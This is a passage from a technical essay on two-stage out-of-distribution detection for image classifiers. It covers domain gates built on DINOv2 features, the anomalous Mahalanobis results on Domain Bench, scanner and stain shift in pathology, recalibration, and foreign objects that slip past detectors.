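where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Features with nothing in common are at right angles, with a squared distance of 2. If the reported thresholds are squared distances, as is usual in nearest-neighbour software, the Rock gate accepted any image whose fiftieth-closest rock photograph had a cosine similarity of at least 0.11. The colon gate demanded about 0.77.

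A handful of images can do this much damage. The follow-up used 1,245 training photographs for Rock, so a threshold at the 99th percentile leaves only about 12 of them above it. If more than a dozen of the photographs are strange, some of those will determine the threshold.

The failure looks sudden when measured by FPR@95. If the gate catches 60 out of 100 out-of-domain images, the second stage must catch 35 of the remaining 40, or 88%, to reach 95. This is only slightly easier than catching 95% without a gate, so the number of false rejections stays high. Once the gate catches 95 by itself, the second stage doesn't need to catch any more, and FPR@95 drops to the gate's own false rejection rate.

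### Choosing the percentile

Lowering the percentile makes the gate stricter. The next table compares three settings, using the cross-entropy ResNet with kNN as the second stage. The second column is the share of valid inputs the gate is expected to reject if new images resemble the training images.

| Gate's percentile | Expected false rejections at the gate | Ten datasets, out-of-domain | Ten datasets, unknown-class | Rock, out-of-domain | Rock, unknown-class |
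|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 25.8% | 64.4% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 7.7% | 64.8% | 60.1% | 76.0% |
| 99th | 1% | 2.5% | 64.3% | 52.5% | 75.1% |
| 98th | 2% | 2.2% | 63.8% | 27.9% | 76.1% |

On Rock, moving the gate's threshold from the 99th to the 98th percentile nearly halved the out-of-domain figure but did not bring it down to the frozen features' 6.6%. Those features catch 95% of out-of-domain images only when the detector rejects about 6.6% of valid rocks, and a gate at the 98th percentile rejects only 2%. A threshold near the 93rd percentile might work, but few operators would want to reject one in fifteen valid photographs before the second stage.

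For the other ten datasets, the 99th percentile looks like a sensible default. Raising it to the 99.9th tripled the out-of-domain figure. Lowering it to the 98th improved that figure by 0.3 points but doubled the expected false rejections, and with the contrastive ResNet it brought no improvement (3.3% against 3.2%).

Yang and colleagues describe the second column as a minimum, since at percentile $p$, written as a fraction, the detector should reject at least $1-p$ of valid inputs. When a threshold is unusually high, it makes sense to look at the most distant training images before changing the percentile, because removing a picture of a countertop from a rock collection doesn't increase false rejections of rocks.

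Several of the published results are below this floor. With the 99th percentile and kNN, the cross-entropy ResNet scored 0.2% on colon slides, 0.4% on Tissue and 0.1% on Plant for out-of-domain images. A detector that rejects 1% of valid inputs at the gate can't have a false-rejection rate below 1%. The gate may have rejected fewer test images than expected, or the evaluation may not have treated its rejections as final. The results with Mahalanobis distance make the second possibility more likely.

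### The anomaly with Mahalanobis distance

On Food, the gated detector built on the cross-entropy ResNet had an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 2.3% with kNN, 2.2% with ReAct and 39.1% with Mahalanobis distance. The published algorithm should not produce such a gap, because it rejects every image that the gate rejects, whichever score it uses next.

The second stage can matter when the gate catches fewer than 95% of the out-of-domain images, as on Rock, but that doesn't explain the result on Food. The 2.3% and 2.2% show that the gate caught nearly everything it needed to there. Without a gate, Mahalanobis distance did better on Food than kNN (52.1% against 62.7%), so it should have done at least as well on the images the gate missed. The same kind of gate in front of the fine-tuned DINOv2 gave 2.1%, 1.9% and 2.1% with the three scores.

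There were other cases besides Food. On Garbage, the cross-entropy ResNet's rate with the gate was 2.1% using kNN and 12.7% using Mahalanobis distance. On Cards, the gate lowered the contrastive ResNet's rate using Mahalanobis distance only from 15.5% to 15.0%, although Yang and colleagues write that the gate reduced the rate by a significant margin in every case.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz) compared Mahalanobis distance across many pretrained networks and found that its performance depends heavily on the features and can shift with pretraining data and fine-tuning. This explains why the score might do badly alone, but not how it undoes a rejection that came before it.

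The colon results are a better clue, and they suggest that the gate only adjusted the scores slightly. With Mahalanobis distance, the gate reduced FPR@95 by between 42% and 48% on each of the eight out-of-domain collections, for example from 27.7% to 15.5% on digits and from 3.1% to 1.8% on Tiny ImageNet. If the gate's rejections had been final, all eight rates would have fallen to about the same low level, as they did with kNN. Instead, the gated rates rise and fall with the ungated ones.

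Yang and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may come from how the evaluation merged the two stages. The published algorithm returns only a yes or a no, but FPR@95 requires a ranking of all the images, so the software must give each image a single number. It might, for example, add a fixed bonus of 1,000 to the second-stage score of any image that the gate rejects. A kNN distance between vectors of length one never exceeds 2, so this bonus would always rank rejected images above accepted ones. But Mahalanobis distances can run into the thousands, so a rejected X-ray with a distance of 1,500 would score 2,500, below an accepted slide with a distance of 3,000.

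This would explain several of the odd results. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every feature, so it tends to be larger for a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, than for the small DINOv2, which has 384. That fits the absence of a gap with the fine-tuned DINOv2. The bonus would also preserve the ranking among rejected images, so a threshold could fall between them and produce figures below the 1% floor. The code in the paper's supplementary material would show whether this happened.

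Until then, the ResNet results for gated Mahalanobis distance are weak evidence for or against two-stage detection. A designer who relied on the table would choose kNN for the second stage to avoid the 11.8%. That choice might needlessly worsen detection of unknown classes, because Mahalanobis distance had the best average on them with the cross-entropy ResNet.

### How far the results extend

Most of the out-of-domain images are very unlike the training data, so most gates could easily reject them, as with a house number sent to a gate trained on tissue slides. Chest X-rays are somewhat closer to colon slides, since both are medical, but they look nothing alike. The out-of-domain collections never include the other datasets in Domain Bench, even though some are more alike. Colon and Tissue, for example, both contain microscope images of human tissue. Sending kidney images to the colon gate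 would have been a harder test, and it would have imitated a much more believable filing error.

The domains also overlap slightly. CIFAR-100 has a butterfly class, so some of the images counted as out-of-domain for the Butterfly classifier show butterflies. They make up only 1% of CIFAR-100, so they can't have affected the results much.

Five seeds are enough to show that the gate helps with out-of-domain images, because the improvement is large and appears every time, but they are too few to measure precisely how well detectors find unknown classes. In the follow-up, which also used five splits, Yang and colleagues report the ungated unknown-class figure for kNN on colon slides as 40.05% plus or minus 23.44 points. Each split leaves out only three of the nine tissue classes, and some classes are much easier to detect than others. On Food, where each split leaves out 34 classes, the spread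 was under two points. A difference of a few points between two detectors on colon slides therefore means little unless it appears in every split.

No other research group appears to have repeated the Domain Bench experiments. The closest is the follow-up, which reuses eight of the eleven datasets, dropping Butterfly, Cards and Plant. It confirms with a different score that frozen DINOv2 features are excellent for detecting out-of-domain images (1.09%) and poor for detecting unknown classes (81.21%), which supports the reasoning behind the gate. But the follow-up mainly compares ordinary training with teacher-guided training, each with a single score, and doesn't test a gated detector. The figures for the gate still come from one paper by the group that proposed it.

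Domain Bench also leaves out covariate shift. Every valid test image comes from the same dataset as the training images, with no new scanner, camera or hospital. The gate's expected false-rejection rate of 1% therefore applies to the most favourable conditions.

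## Valid inputs that the gate turns away

The two-stage design assumes that a valid input is never out-of-domain. This is true by definition if the domain is "colon slides from any scanner". But the gate uses an image's distance from the stored training images as a proxy for its domain, and a colon slide from a new scanner can be far from all of them.

Yang and colleagues give some examples that don't fit this assumption. They list degraded satellite sensors and upgraded farm sensors among the sources of out-of-domain inputs. But a forest seen through a degraded sensor is still a forest, so if forest is a trained class, the image has a trained class and a foreign domain at once, which the assumption rules out. The same can happen when snow covers fields that the training images showed in summer, or when a system trained on adults receives a child's X-ray.

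### Tracing the slide from the new scanner

Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner and sends a colon slide from the new one to the gate. The tissue belongs to a trained class, but the colours and sharpness differ slightly, so DINOv2 extracts different features from it.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plots the features that H-Optimus-0, a large pathology model, gave to the same tissue on several scanners. The points from each scanner formed a cloud, and the clouds had similar shapes, which suggests that changing the scanner adds nearly the same offset to the features of every slide.

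An offset like this is bad for a distance gate because it affects all the slides together. Suppose DINOv2 behaves the same way and the offset is at right angles to the differences between slides. Then, by Pythagoras, the squared distance from a new slide to every training slide grows by the squared length of the offset. Suppose also that on the old scanner, the squared distance to the fiftieth neighbour follows a bell curve centred on 0.30, with 1% of slides above the colon gate's threshold of 0.47.

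| Squared length of the offset | Valid slides the gate rejects |
|---|---|
| 0 (old scanner) | 1% |
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 66% |

The largest offset moves a typical slide from 0.30 to 0.50, and the gate rejects it even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly.

Uniform training data makes the problem worse. Slides from a single laboratory look alike, so the gate's threshold is low and a small change can push a valid slide past it. An offset of this size would hardly affect the much looser Rock gate, but that gate let in many out-of-domain images.

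### Why good domain features react to scanners

The gate's frozen features keep information about colour, texture and sharpness, which separates slides from X-rays but also separates one scanner's images from another's. DINOv2's training includes nothing to indicate that the first difference matters to a hospital and the second is harmless.

Even models trained on pathology slides keep a good deal of information about where a slide came from. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) measured this in seven such models. One of its measures, the robustness index, looks at each image's nearest neighbours in feature space and counts two kinds: those with the same class but from another medical centre ($SO$), and those with another class but from the same centre ($OS$). The index is

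$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO+OS}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that the centre never outweighs the class. The seven models ranged from 0.47 to 0.86. Phikon-v2 had the lowest value, and its neighbours of these two kinds were more often from the same centre as the image than of the same class.

A second test used tissue that had gone through seven scanners and 13 staining procedures. Each model was given a small patch of a slide and had to find the same spot among 256 patches made under other conditions. The models succeeded in 75% to 98% of cases when only the scanner changed, and in 56% to 83% when only the stain changed. A new stain supplier could therefore make a gate reject more valid slides than a new scanner would. However, the stain comparison is slightly harder because it uses neighbouring slices of tissue rather than the same slice.

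*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli et al., 2025) also found that these models remain biased by the scanner. None of this work tested DINOv2, whose sensitivity to the scanner may be higher or lower.

### Measurements on shifted images

Full-spectrum OOD benchmarks count shifted images of trained classes as valid, so they penalize a detector for rejecting them. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that on one such benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, the scores of valid images spread more widely and came closer to those of OOD images.

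Some scores are more sensitive to style than to new classes. Wang and colleagues applied the energy score to a network trained on ImageNet. It separated ordinary test images from drawings, paintings and other renditions of the same classes with an AUROC of 87.0%. For photographs of new classes, the AUROC was 79.8% on an easy set and 75.0% on a hard one. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the new classes would therefore also reject most of the renditions.

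*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images and reported results for shifted valid images separately. In the table below, AUROC measures how well each detector separates shifted valid images from ordinary valid ones, so a high figure is bad if the system is meant to accept shifted images.

| Shifted valid images | kNN distance | Mahalanobis, one layer | Mahalanobis, many layers | Energy |
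|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell images from other scanners | 58.0% | 58.6% | 99.2% | 54.5% |
| Surgical frames with smoke | 34.1% | 56.0% | 65.1% | 32.0% |
| Brain MRI, other scanner or scan type | 98.8% | 96.3% | 100.0% | 33.9% |

Under the bell-curve model used earlier for combining stages, a threshold that rejects 1% of ordinary images would reject about 2% of the shifted ones at an AUROC of 58%, and about 86% at an AUROC of 99.2%. A new scanner can therefore cause few false rejections or many, depending on the score. The effect also depends on the kind of image, since kNN distance hardly changed with new scanners on cell images but changed a lot on brain scans. However, the brain scans include a second type of MRI, which is a bigger change than a new scanner.

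The Mahalanobis detector that uses many layers had the best overall results in the benchmark, but Gutbrod and colleagues explain that this is misleading because the early layers of a network respond to edges and colours, which change with the scanner. The detector separated the cell images almost perfectly when species, cell type, scanner and institution all differed from the training data, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. A gate that performs very well on images from other hospitals may therefore be detecting differences between scanners.

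All these detectors used features from networks trained on the task's labels, so the figures don't measure the false-rejection rate of a DINOv2 gate. They do show that the rate on ordinary test images is a poor predictor of the rate on shifted ones.

Strong shifts can reverse a detector's ranking. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, to both the valid and the OOD images. With ImageNet as the valid data, the average AUROC of kNN distance fell from 75.9% to 37.8%, so damaged photographs of familiar objects usually scored as more anomalous than damaged photographs of unfamiliar ones. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability, which needs no stored training data, fell only from 86.9% to 72.8%. The damage was at the highest standard severity, far beyond what a working scanner should produce. The reversal also did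 not appear with every network, and on CIFAR-100 the AUROC of kNN distance fell only from 81.2% to 65.4%.

### The dispute over rejecting shifted inputs

The argument for accepting shifted inputs is that they still belong to trained classes. The tissue on the new slide does, so a better classifier would label it correctly. Tamang and colleagues hold that a model should generalise to covariate shift and reject only new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the milder claim that when the shift is small, many users would prefer a system that keeps working to one that raises an alarm. If a gate rejects two thirds of a hospital's slides because of a new scanner, the classifier is nearly useless there.

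The argument for rejecting valid inputs is that classifiers can perform poorly on them. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, used 200 breast cancer cases and four scanners to test models that find dividing cells. The models had an average F1 score of 0.683 (1 is perfect) when tested on the scanner they were trained on, and 0.325 when tested on a different one. Predictions from a different scanner are therefore not worth having, even though the slides contain nothing new. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found a loss of performance in 11 of 14 settings, with the largest losses on MRI and minimal losses on CT.

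*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) concludes that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network's output unreliable. Gutbrod and colleagues add that privacy rules often keep medical training sets small, so it may not be possible to make a model robust to every scanner, and detecting unfamiliar scanners may be more useful.

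The two positions differ only because they make different assumptions about whether the classifier still works on the new scanner. Rejecting the slides wastes good ones if it does, and accepting them is dangerous if it doesn't. A gate has trouble distinguishing these cases because distance in feature space is weak evidence of whether the classifier still works. Aubreville also measured the distance between scanners, using a standard measure of how easily a model can tell two sets of images apart, and found that it did not reflect the loss of performance. In tests with ink marks on skin photographs, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* found only a weak correlation (0.39) between loss of accuracy and detection.

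The harm from a shift also depends on the task. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that smoke in a surgical video often covers only the background, so it can have little effect on an instrument classifier. The same smoke would probably harm an organ classifier more. A gate built on frozen features gives a frame the same distance regardless of which classifier follows.

### Rejecting whatever the classifier would get wrong

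In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) propose that an ideal system accepts an input if its class is known and the classifier labels it correctly, and rejects everything else, including misclassified images from the old scanner. This rule settles the dispute over the slide from the new scanner, which the system should accept if the classifier labels it correctly and reject if not.

This is the most sensible of the three goals, since a hospital cares which scanner took an image only if it affects whether the label is correct. It is also the hardest to reach, because the gate has to guess whether the label is correct, and the guess is least reliable on the images where it is most needed. Zhu and Zhang trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on increasingly damaged images. As the damage grew, the network's confidence became worse at separating its wrong answers from its right ones, and known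 classes became harder to tell from unknown ones.

Their remedy adds two small trainable modules to a frozen network. One learns from altered copies of the training images, to cope with covariate shift, and the other learns from outside images, to reject new classes. A weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them:

$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{cov}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{sem}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{cov}}$ and $\tau_{\text{sem}}$ are the changes that the two modules make to the network. An operator can change $\alpha$ without retraining, for instance when a car drives from a sunny city into fog.

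The same principle is easier to apply to a new scanner, because a hospital can decide once whether the system should accept that scanner instead of judging each slide separately. To decide, it can label a few hundred slides from the scanner and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. With 200 slides, a measured accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the accuracy is good enough, the hospital then needs to stop the gate from rejecting the scanner's slides.

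### Widening the reference set or the threshold

The hospital can add slides from the new scanner to the gate's stored set, but it needs well over 50, from different patients and covering every kind of tissue. The gate uses the distance to an input's fiftieth nearest neighbour. If the set holds only 30 slides from the new scanner, the fiftieth neighbour of the next one will usually come from the old scanner, and the distance will still include most of the offset.

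A small batch can also do harm. If the 30 slides make up more than 1% of the stored set, their large distances can raise the threshold for all slides, as the odd photographs did on Rock.

Collecting training data from several sites helps the classifier as well, but doesn't guarantee that it performs well at each one. *Mind the Gap* (2022) trained a tumour segmentation network on images from several scanners and found that performance still differed widely between them. Every model did worst on the same scanner, even though all the training sets included its images. A gate would accept slides from that scanner as familiar, and the predictions would still be poor.

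Setting a separate threshold for each scanner avoids mixing their data. The system can usually choose the right threshold from the file's metadata, which identifies the device or site. In the example with an offset of 0.20, raising the new scanner's threshold from 0.47 to 0.67 brings its false rejections back to 1%. However, this loosens the gate for that scanner and requires a separate set of calibration slides. With conformal p-values, a 1% level requires data from at least 99 patients per scanner, which a small clinic may take months to collect.

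### Correcting the features

An operator can instead try to remove the offset before the gate measures distance. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) does this without changing the model. Its method learns from slides scanned on two scanners. For a new slide, it uses other regions of the same slide to predict how far the scanner has shifted the features, then corrects them. Across five scanners and two models, this reduced the average distance between matching features by 16.3% to 38.5%.

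If the same reductions applied to the length of the offset in the last row of the table above, false rejections would fall from 66% to between 34% and 10%. The gate would still reject at least ten times as many valid slides as its designer intended.

Fine-tuning the model goes further. *Contrastive fine-tuning* introduces SPECTRA, which trains small add-on modules to give the same spot of tissue similar features under different scanners and stains, and to give different spots different features. It raised the robustness index of all seven models to between 0.84 and 0.91. In matching tests on scanner and stain combinations left out of training, the models found the right patch at least 99% of the time across scanners and 88% of the time across stains. The benefit may therefore extend to scanners the hospital buys later.

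A model trained to ignore differences in appearance may also lose some of the information the gate relies on. The SPECTRA tests all use tissue, so an operator would need to check that the adapted features still separate slides from X-rays. The operator would also have to recompute the stored features and the threshold, because every distance changes.

### Drift, recalibration and absorbed faults

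Some shifts happen gradually, as stains vary from batch to batch, lamps age and the mix of patients changes. A threshold calibrated in January may reject far more than 1% of valid slides by December, with no single event to explain it.

A daily count of the gate's rejections gives early warning that something has changed. A laboratory that processes 1,000 valid slides a day should see about ten false rejections a day. If the slides are independent, it should see more than 20 in a day less than once a year. A jump to 40 therefore signals a change. The cause could be the scanner or a misrouted batch of X-rays, so somebody has to look at the rejected images before adjusting anything.

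Scheduled recalibration repeats the original procedure on recent slides, perhaps every quarter and after any change of equipment. It requires slides that people have confirmed as valid. A sample of only the slides that the gate accepted would leave out the valid slides that it wrongly rejects. The new threshold would then be too low, and each recalibration would tighten the gate a little more.

Updating the stored set automatically has the opposite danger, that the gate will learn to accept bad inputs. Suppose the system adds every accepted slide to the set while dust slowly builds up on the scanner's lens. Each day's slides are only slightly blurrier than the previous day's, so the gate accepts them and they become the reference for the next day. After a year, it may accept slides that are too blurred to classify. A monitor that learns the sound of a factory pump in this way could keep accepting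 the noise of a failing bearing until the bearing breaks. The gate can also come to accept a sudden fault, since about fifty similar bad images in the stored set are enough to make the next one look familiar.

Lee and colleagues' method, DART, updates automatically as inputs arrive. It keeps two running averages of features, one for inputs it classifies as familiar and one for inputs it classifies as unfamiliar. It scores each new input by which average is closer, then relies on its own predictions to update both averages. On the damaged ImageNet images where the AUROC of kNN distance fell to 37.8%, DART reached 89.1%.

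However, wrong early guesses can swap the two averages, and later updates then keep them swapped. To correct this, Lee and colleagues regularly check the averages against the classifier's softmax probabilities and swap them back if needed. The method also works best when the unfamiliar inputs resemble each other. In a test that mixed five OOD collections, the AUROC was only 68.1%. A gate may receive X-rays, blank images and holiday photographs in the same week, so one average may not represent them well. In the main tests, half of each batch was OOD, though Lee and colleagues report that tracking stays reliable when only 1% is OOD if the averages start in the right place.

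### Sending borderline slides to a person

A yes-or-no gate treats a slightly unusual slide and an X-ray alike. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the right response depends on the kind of shift, since some inputs should be discarded and others are useful for updating the model. They prove that any detector that relies on a single score will produce the same score distribution for some quite different kinds of data. In their tests on CIFAR-10, common detectors separated OOD images from valid ones well but were much worse at distinguishing between kinds of OOD images.

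Their own method takes many measurements of each image with a diffusion model, which adds a lot of computation to a gate. A second threshold is a compromise that needs less computation. The colon gate could accept slides up to 0.47, send those between 0.47 and 1.0 to a pathologist, and reject anything above 1.0. Most of the new scanner's slides would fall in the middle band, and X-rays should fall above it if their features differ as much as the Domain Bench results suggest.

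Reviewing the rejected slides takes a lot of work at first. If the new scanner produces 200 slides a day and the gate holds back 66% of them, a pathologist has 132 extra slides to examine a day. But the review also produces the confirmed labels the hospital needs to measure the classifier's accuracy and recalibrate the gate. If the accuracy is acceptable, the pathologist can review fewer slides after a few days. If it is poor, the hospital should keep the scanner out of the system until somebody retrains the classifier.

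### Unequal rejection

A gate built from past data tends to reject inputs from people and places that the data underrepresent. Under the fifty-neighbour rule, a clinic with 5,000 slides in the stored set has plenty of close neighbours for its own patients' slides, but a clinic with 20 has too few, so the gate compares its patients' slides mainly with those from other clinics. If the smaller clinic's slides look different, more of them exceed the threshold and are rejected.

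Yang and colleagues report results by dataset, so readers can't tell whether false rejections come mainly from one hospital or patient group. Measuring the false rejection rate for each group is difficult when the groups are small. If the gate rejects 6 of 200 valid slides from a clinic, the observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 6%.

Site and disease can also be hard to separate. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, has slides from more than 140 institutions, but each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. If a gate rejected many slides under one code, it would be unclear from the code alone whether the laboratory or the disease was the cause. The same problem arises when a hospital network sends all its patients with a rare cancer to one clinic. A gate that reacts to that clinic's scanner would reject those patients'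 images far more often than anyone else's.

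## Inputs that pass both stages by mistake

An OOD input gets a label only if both stages accept it. Images of unknown classes from the training domain are supposed to pass the domain check, so they get a label whenever the second stage fails to reject them. For images from other domains, both stages have to fail, which happens most easily when an image's differences from the training domain barely change the features either stage uses.

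### Unknown classes

Only the second stage can catch a slide of a tissue type that was not in the training data, so a better first stage would not help. The second stage did poorly at catching such slides on Domain Bench.

Unknown classes that resemble the trained ones are the easiest to miss. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that sorts lung slides into two common cancers. Their detector, ZIO, separated non-cancerous lung conditions from the two cancers with an AUROC of about 97%, but reached only 87% for rare lung cancers such as small-cell carcinoma, where the best competing detector reached 80%. The slides of unknown classes came from different collections than those of the two trained cancers, so differences in preparation may have helped the detectors.

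### Nearby domains

If the designer defines the domain as "lung slides", the gate should reject a breast slide. Domain Bench doesn't test inputs this close to the domain, but Kahya and colleagues gave the lung classifier slides of other organs and slides with another kind of stain. The table compares three of their detectors, which all start from TITAN, a model pretrained on pathology slides and text.

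- The kNN detector uses the features of a small network trained on the lung labels, with TITAN's features as its input.
- The example detector leaves TITAN frozen. It stores one slide of each cancer and scores a new slide by its cosine similarity to the closer of the two.
- ZIO adds text. For each class $c$ it combines the example slide's features $v_c$ with the features $t_c$ of a written description, giving $w_c = (v_c+t_c)/\|v_c+t_c\|$, and compares new slides with that.

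The figures are the share of foreign slides accepted when the threshold passes 95% of valid lung slides, so lower is better.

| Foreign slides | kNN, label-trained features | One example per class, frozen features | ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody stain | 80.9% | 16.6% | 0.1% |
| Brain tumour | 88.6% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Colon cancer | 88.1% | 24.3% | 6.6% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 80.8% | 26.2% | 18.9% |
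| Breast cancer | 84.8% | 36.6% | 22.6% |

Frozen features did far better than label-trained ones, which supports using them in a gate for close domains too. But more than a third of breast slides still passed the detector with frozen features, even though TITAN specialises in pathology. Many breast, colon and pancreatic cancers grow from gland tissue, as one of the two lung cancers does, and they look almost the same under a microscope. The samples also contain little healthy tissue that would reveal the organ. A gate with thousands of stored slides might do better than one with a single example per class, whose results varied a lot depending on the example chosen.

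Changing the pretrained model can undo a good result. With CONCH, which computes features for small patches of a slide, ZIO accepted only 2% of brain tumour slides, so testing on those alone would have made it look reliable. But it accepted 80% of colon slides from the collection that supplied the valid lung slides, and 19% from another collection. The cause of this gap is uncertain. The detector may have been responding partly to differences in preparation, but pancreatic slides showed the opposite pattern, with 16% accepted from the same collection and 53% from another.

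Gutbrod and colleagues found a similar gap between near and far inputs in their medical benchmark. On cell images, kNN distance had an AUROC of 90.2% for images from unrelated medical tests but 61.6% for cells from other cancers and species, not much better than chance.

The second stage may not catch inputs that the first stage wrongly accepts. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier on surgical instruments in gallbladder operations and tested it on robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. Its confidence averaged 94% when it labelled a foreign frame "grasper" and 79% when it gave a valid frame that label. A second stage based on softmax probability would therefore have rated these foreign frames, on average, as more familiar than the valid ones.

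There is less evidence for satellite images, and *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) notes that few studies explore OOD detection in this field. The paper separates near shifts, such as a change of season or cloud cover within one satellite's images, from far shifts, such as a change of satellite or sensor type.

### Unknown classes in an unfamiliar style

An operator who loosens the domain check to admit images from a new scanner or sensor also admits images of unknown classes from that device. The second stage must then detect unknown classes among images that all differ slightly from the training images. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) tested this situation in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*.

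In the intra-domain tests, known and unknown classes came from the same dataset. The datasets covered textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects. The cross-domain tests used objects in six visual styles, such as clip art. The detector stored images of the known classes in some styles, then had to separate known from unknown classes in a style it had not stored.

Frozen DINOv2 features with kNN distance averaged 79.8% AUROC in the intra-domain tests and 71.3% in the cross-domain tests, even when the detector had stored images in the five other styles. DINOv2 reached 92.5% with a similar distance score on a standard benchmark that takes its OOD images from different datasets. That benchmark is easier, so its result would be a poor guide to performance in the other two situations.

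Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the known classes raised the cross-domain AUROC to 74.8%. But at a threshold that passed 95% of known-class images, the fine-tuned detector accepted 83.2% of unknown-class images, slightly more than the 80.8% accepted by the frozen one. Cappio Borlino and colleagues explain that fine-tuning fits the features to the known classes, which draws some unfamiliar images close to them. The typical scores of known-class and unknown-class images move apart, but their ranges overlap more.

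Averaging the weights of the frozen and fine-tuned networks raised the cross-domain AUROC to 78.6% and slightly improved the intra-domain results. Using CLIP to compare each image with the names of the known classes gave 81.7%. Names have no visual style, so this avoided a style mismatch with stored images. The method did poorly on textures, aerial patterns and car models, so it would suit a second stage only where the class names describe the images well.

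### A foreign part in a familiar scene

The gate should accept a skin photograph with ink on it, or a road image with a sofa on the road, because each image still belongs to the expected domain. The second stage should detect the ink or the sofa, but it can miss them if, like the gate, it uses one set of features for the whole image.

The small DINOv2 model divides an image into 256 patches and summarises them in one feature vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that this vector is the average of the patch features, and that ink on five patches moves each patch's features by a distance of 1. The average then moves by at most 5/256, or about 0.02. If that movement is at right angles to the existing differences between images, it adds about 0.0004 to the squared distances that the gate measures. In the scanner example, a typical valid slide was 0.17 below the threshold, so the ink would make practically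 no difference.

Scoring every patch separately would make the ink obvious but cause false alarms. If each patch of a valid image has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its threshold, and the patches are independent, about 23% of valid images will have at least one alarm. To bring that down to 1%, the false-alarm rate per patch would have to be only 0.004%, and a threshold that strict would miss faint anomalies.

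In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that divides an object into functional parts and averages the patches within each one. In the example above, ink on five patches of a 20-patch part would move that part's average by 0.25 instead of 0.02. The method also checks how the parts fit together, because an unfamiliar object can consist entirely of familiar parts. A cup has a body and a handle much like a basket's, but the handle is in a different place. Scoring each patch separately misses this difference. The researchers report that their method cut the share of OOD images accepted by about 55% on a benchmark of finely distinguished classes.

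Systems for driving can score every pixel. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) describes such a detector. On road scenes in adverse conditions, its average precision was 81.6%. Average precision summarises, across thresholds, what share of the flagged pixels belong to foreign objects. In an early test on satellite images with unfamiliar objects such as ships and aeroplanes, the detector's average precision was 48.4%.

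### The Invisible Gorilla study

A foreign part can also go undetected because of its colour. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* found that detectors are better at catching a foreign mark when it resembles the region that the classifier relies on. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, red ink was easier to detect than black ink, even though black ink differs more from the training images.

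The researchers tested 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations on skin photographs, chest X-rays, pills and metal nuts. They labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the foreign mark. To check that colour itself was responsible, they recoloured the charts beside some lesions, leaving the rest of each photograph unchanged. Most detectors still did worse when the chart's colour differed from the lesion's.

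The chest X-ray experiment gives the clearest evidence of cause. The classifier was trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright. The researchers added small squares covering 1% of each image, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was an average of 6.31% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, the AUROC was instead an average of 4.28% higher for dark squares.

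On skin photographs, detectors that used the network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the mark's colour was dissimilar. Those that relied mainly on the network's outputs lost 1.5 points, although many of them were weaker to begin with. The table gives AUROCs for ink on manufactured parts.

| Detector | Pills, similar ink | Pills, dissimilar ink | Nuts, similar ink | Nuts, dissimilar ink |
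|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 93.3% | 86.2% | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.9% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 58.3% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.5% | 78.3% | 58.8% | 45.3% |

The individual figures are imprecise because there were only 18 inked pills and 16 inked nuts, but the direction is the same in every row.

The proposed explanation is that changes in the mark's colour tend to lie along directions in which valid images vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance discounts those directions, so even a large colour change adds little to the score. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap for several detectors. Training on images with randomly altered colours did not reliably narrow it, and the stronger version reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

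These misses matter because ink can reduce diagnostic accuracy, which fell by about 20 points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. Detectors easily caught colour charts that covered more than 10% of the image, whatever the charts' colour, so the researchers left them out.

The study did not test DINOv2 or any other foundation model because their pretraining data may have included the test images. A DINOv2 gate is not trained on lesions, so it may not have the same bias toward lesion-like colours. But using a separate model does not guarantee avoiding the problem, since five detectors that worked independently of the classifier lost 6.8 points on average, with large differences between them.

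### Domains that the gate's model has rarely seen

A gate depends on its pretrained model giving different features to different domains. If the model has seen few images of a certain kind, such as medical scans, it may give all of them similar features. A gate for brain scans could then accept liver scans, because the model represents both as blurry grey shapes.

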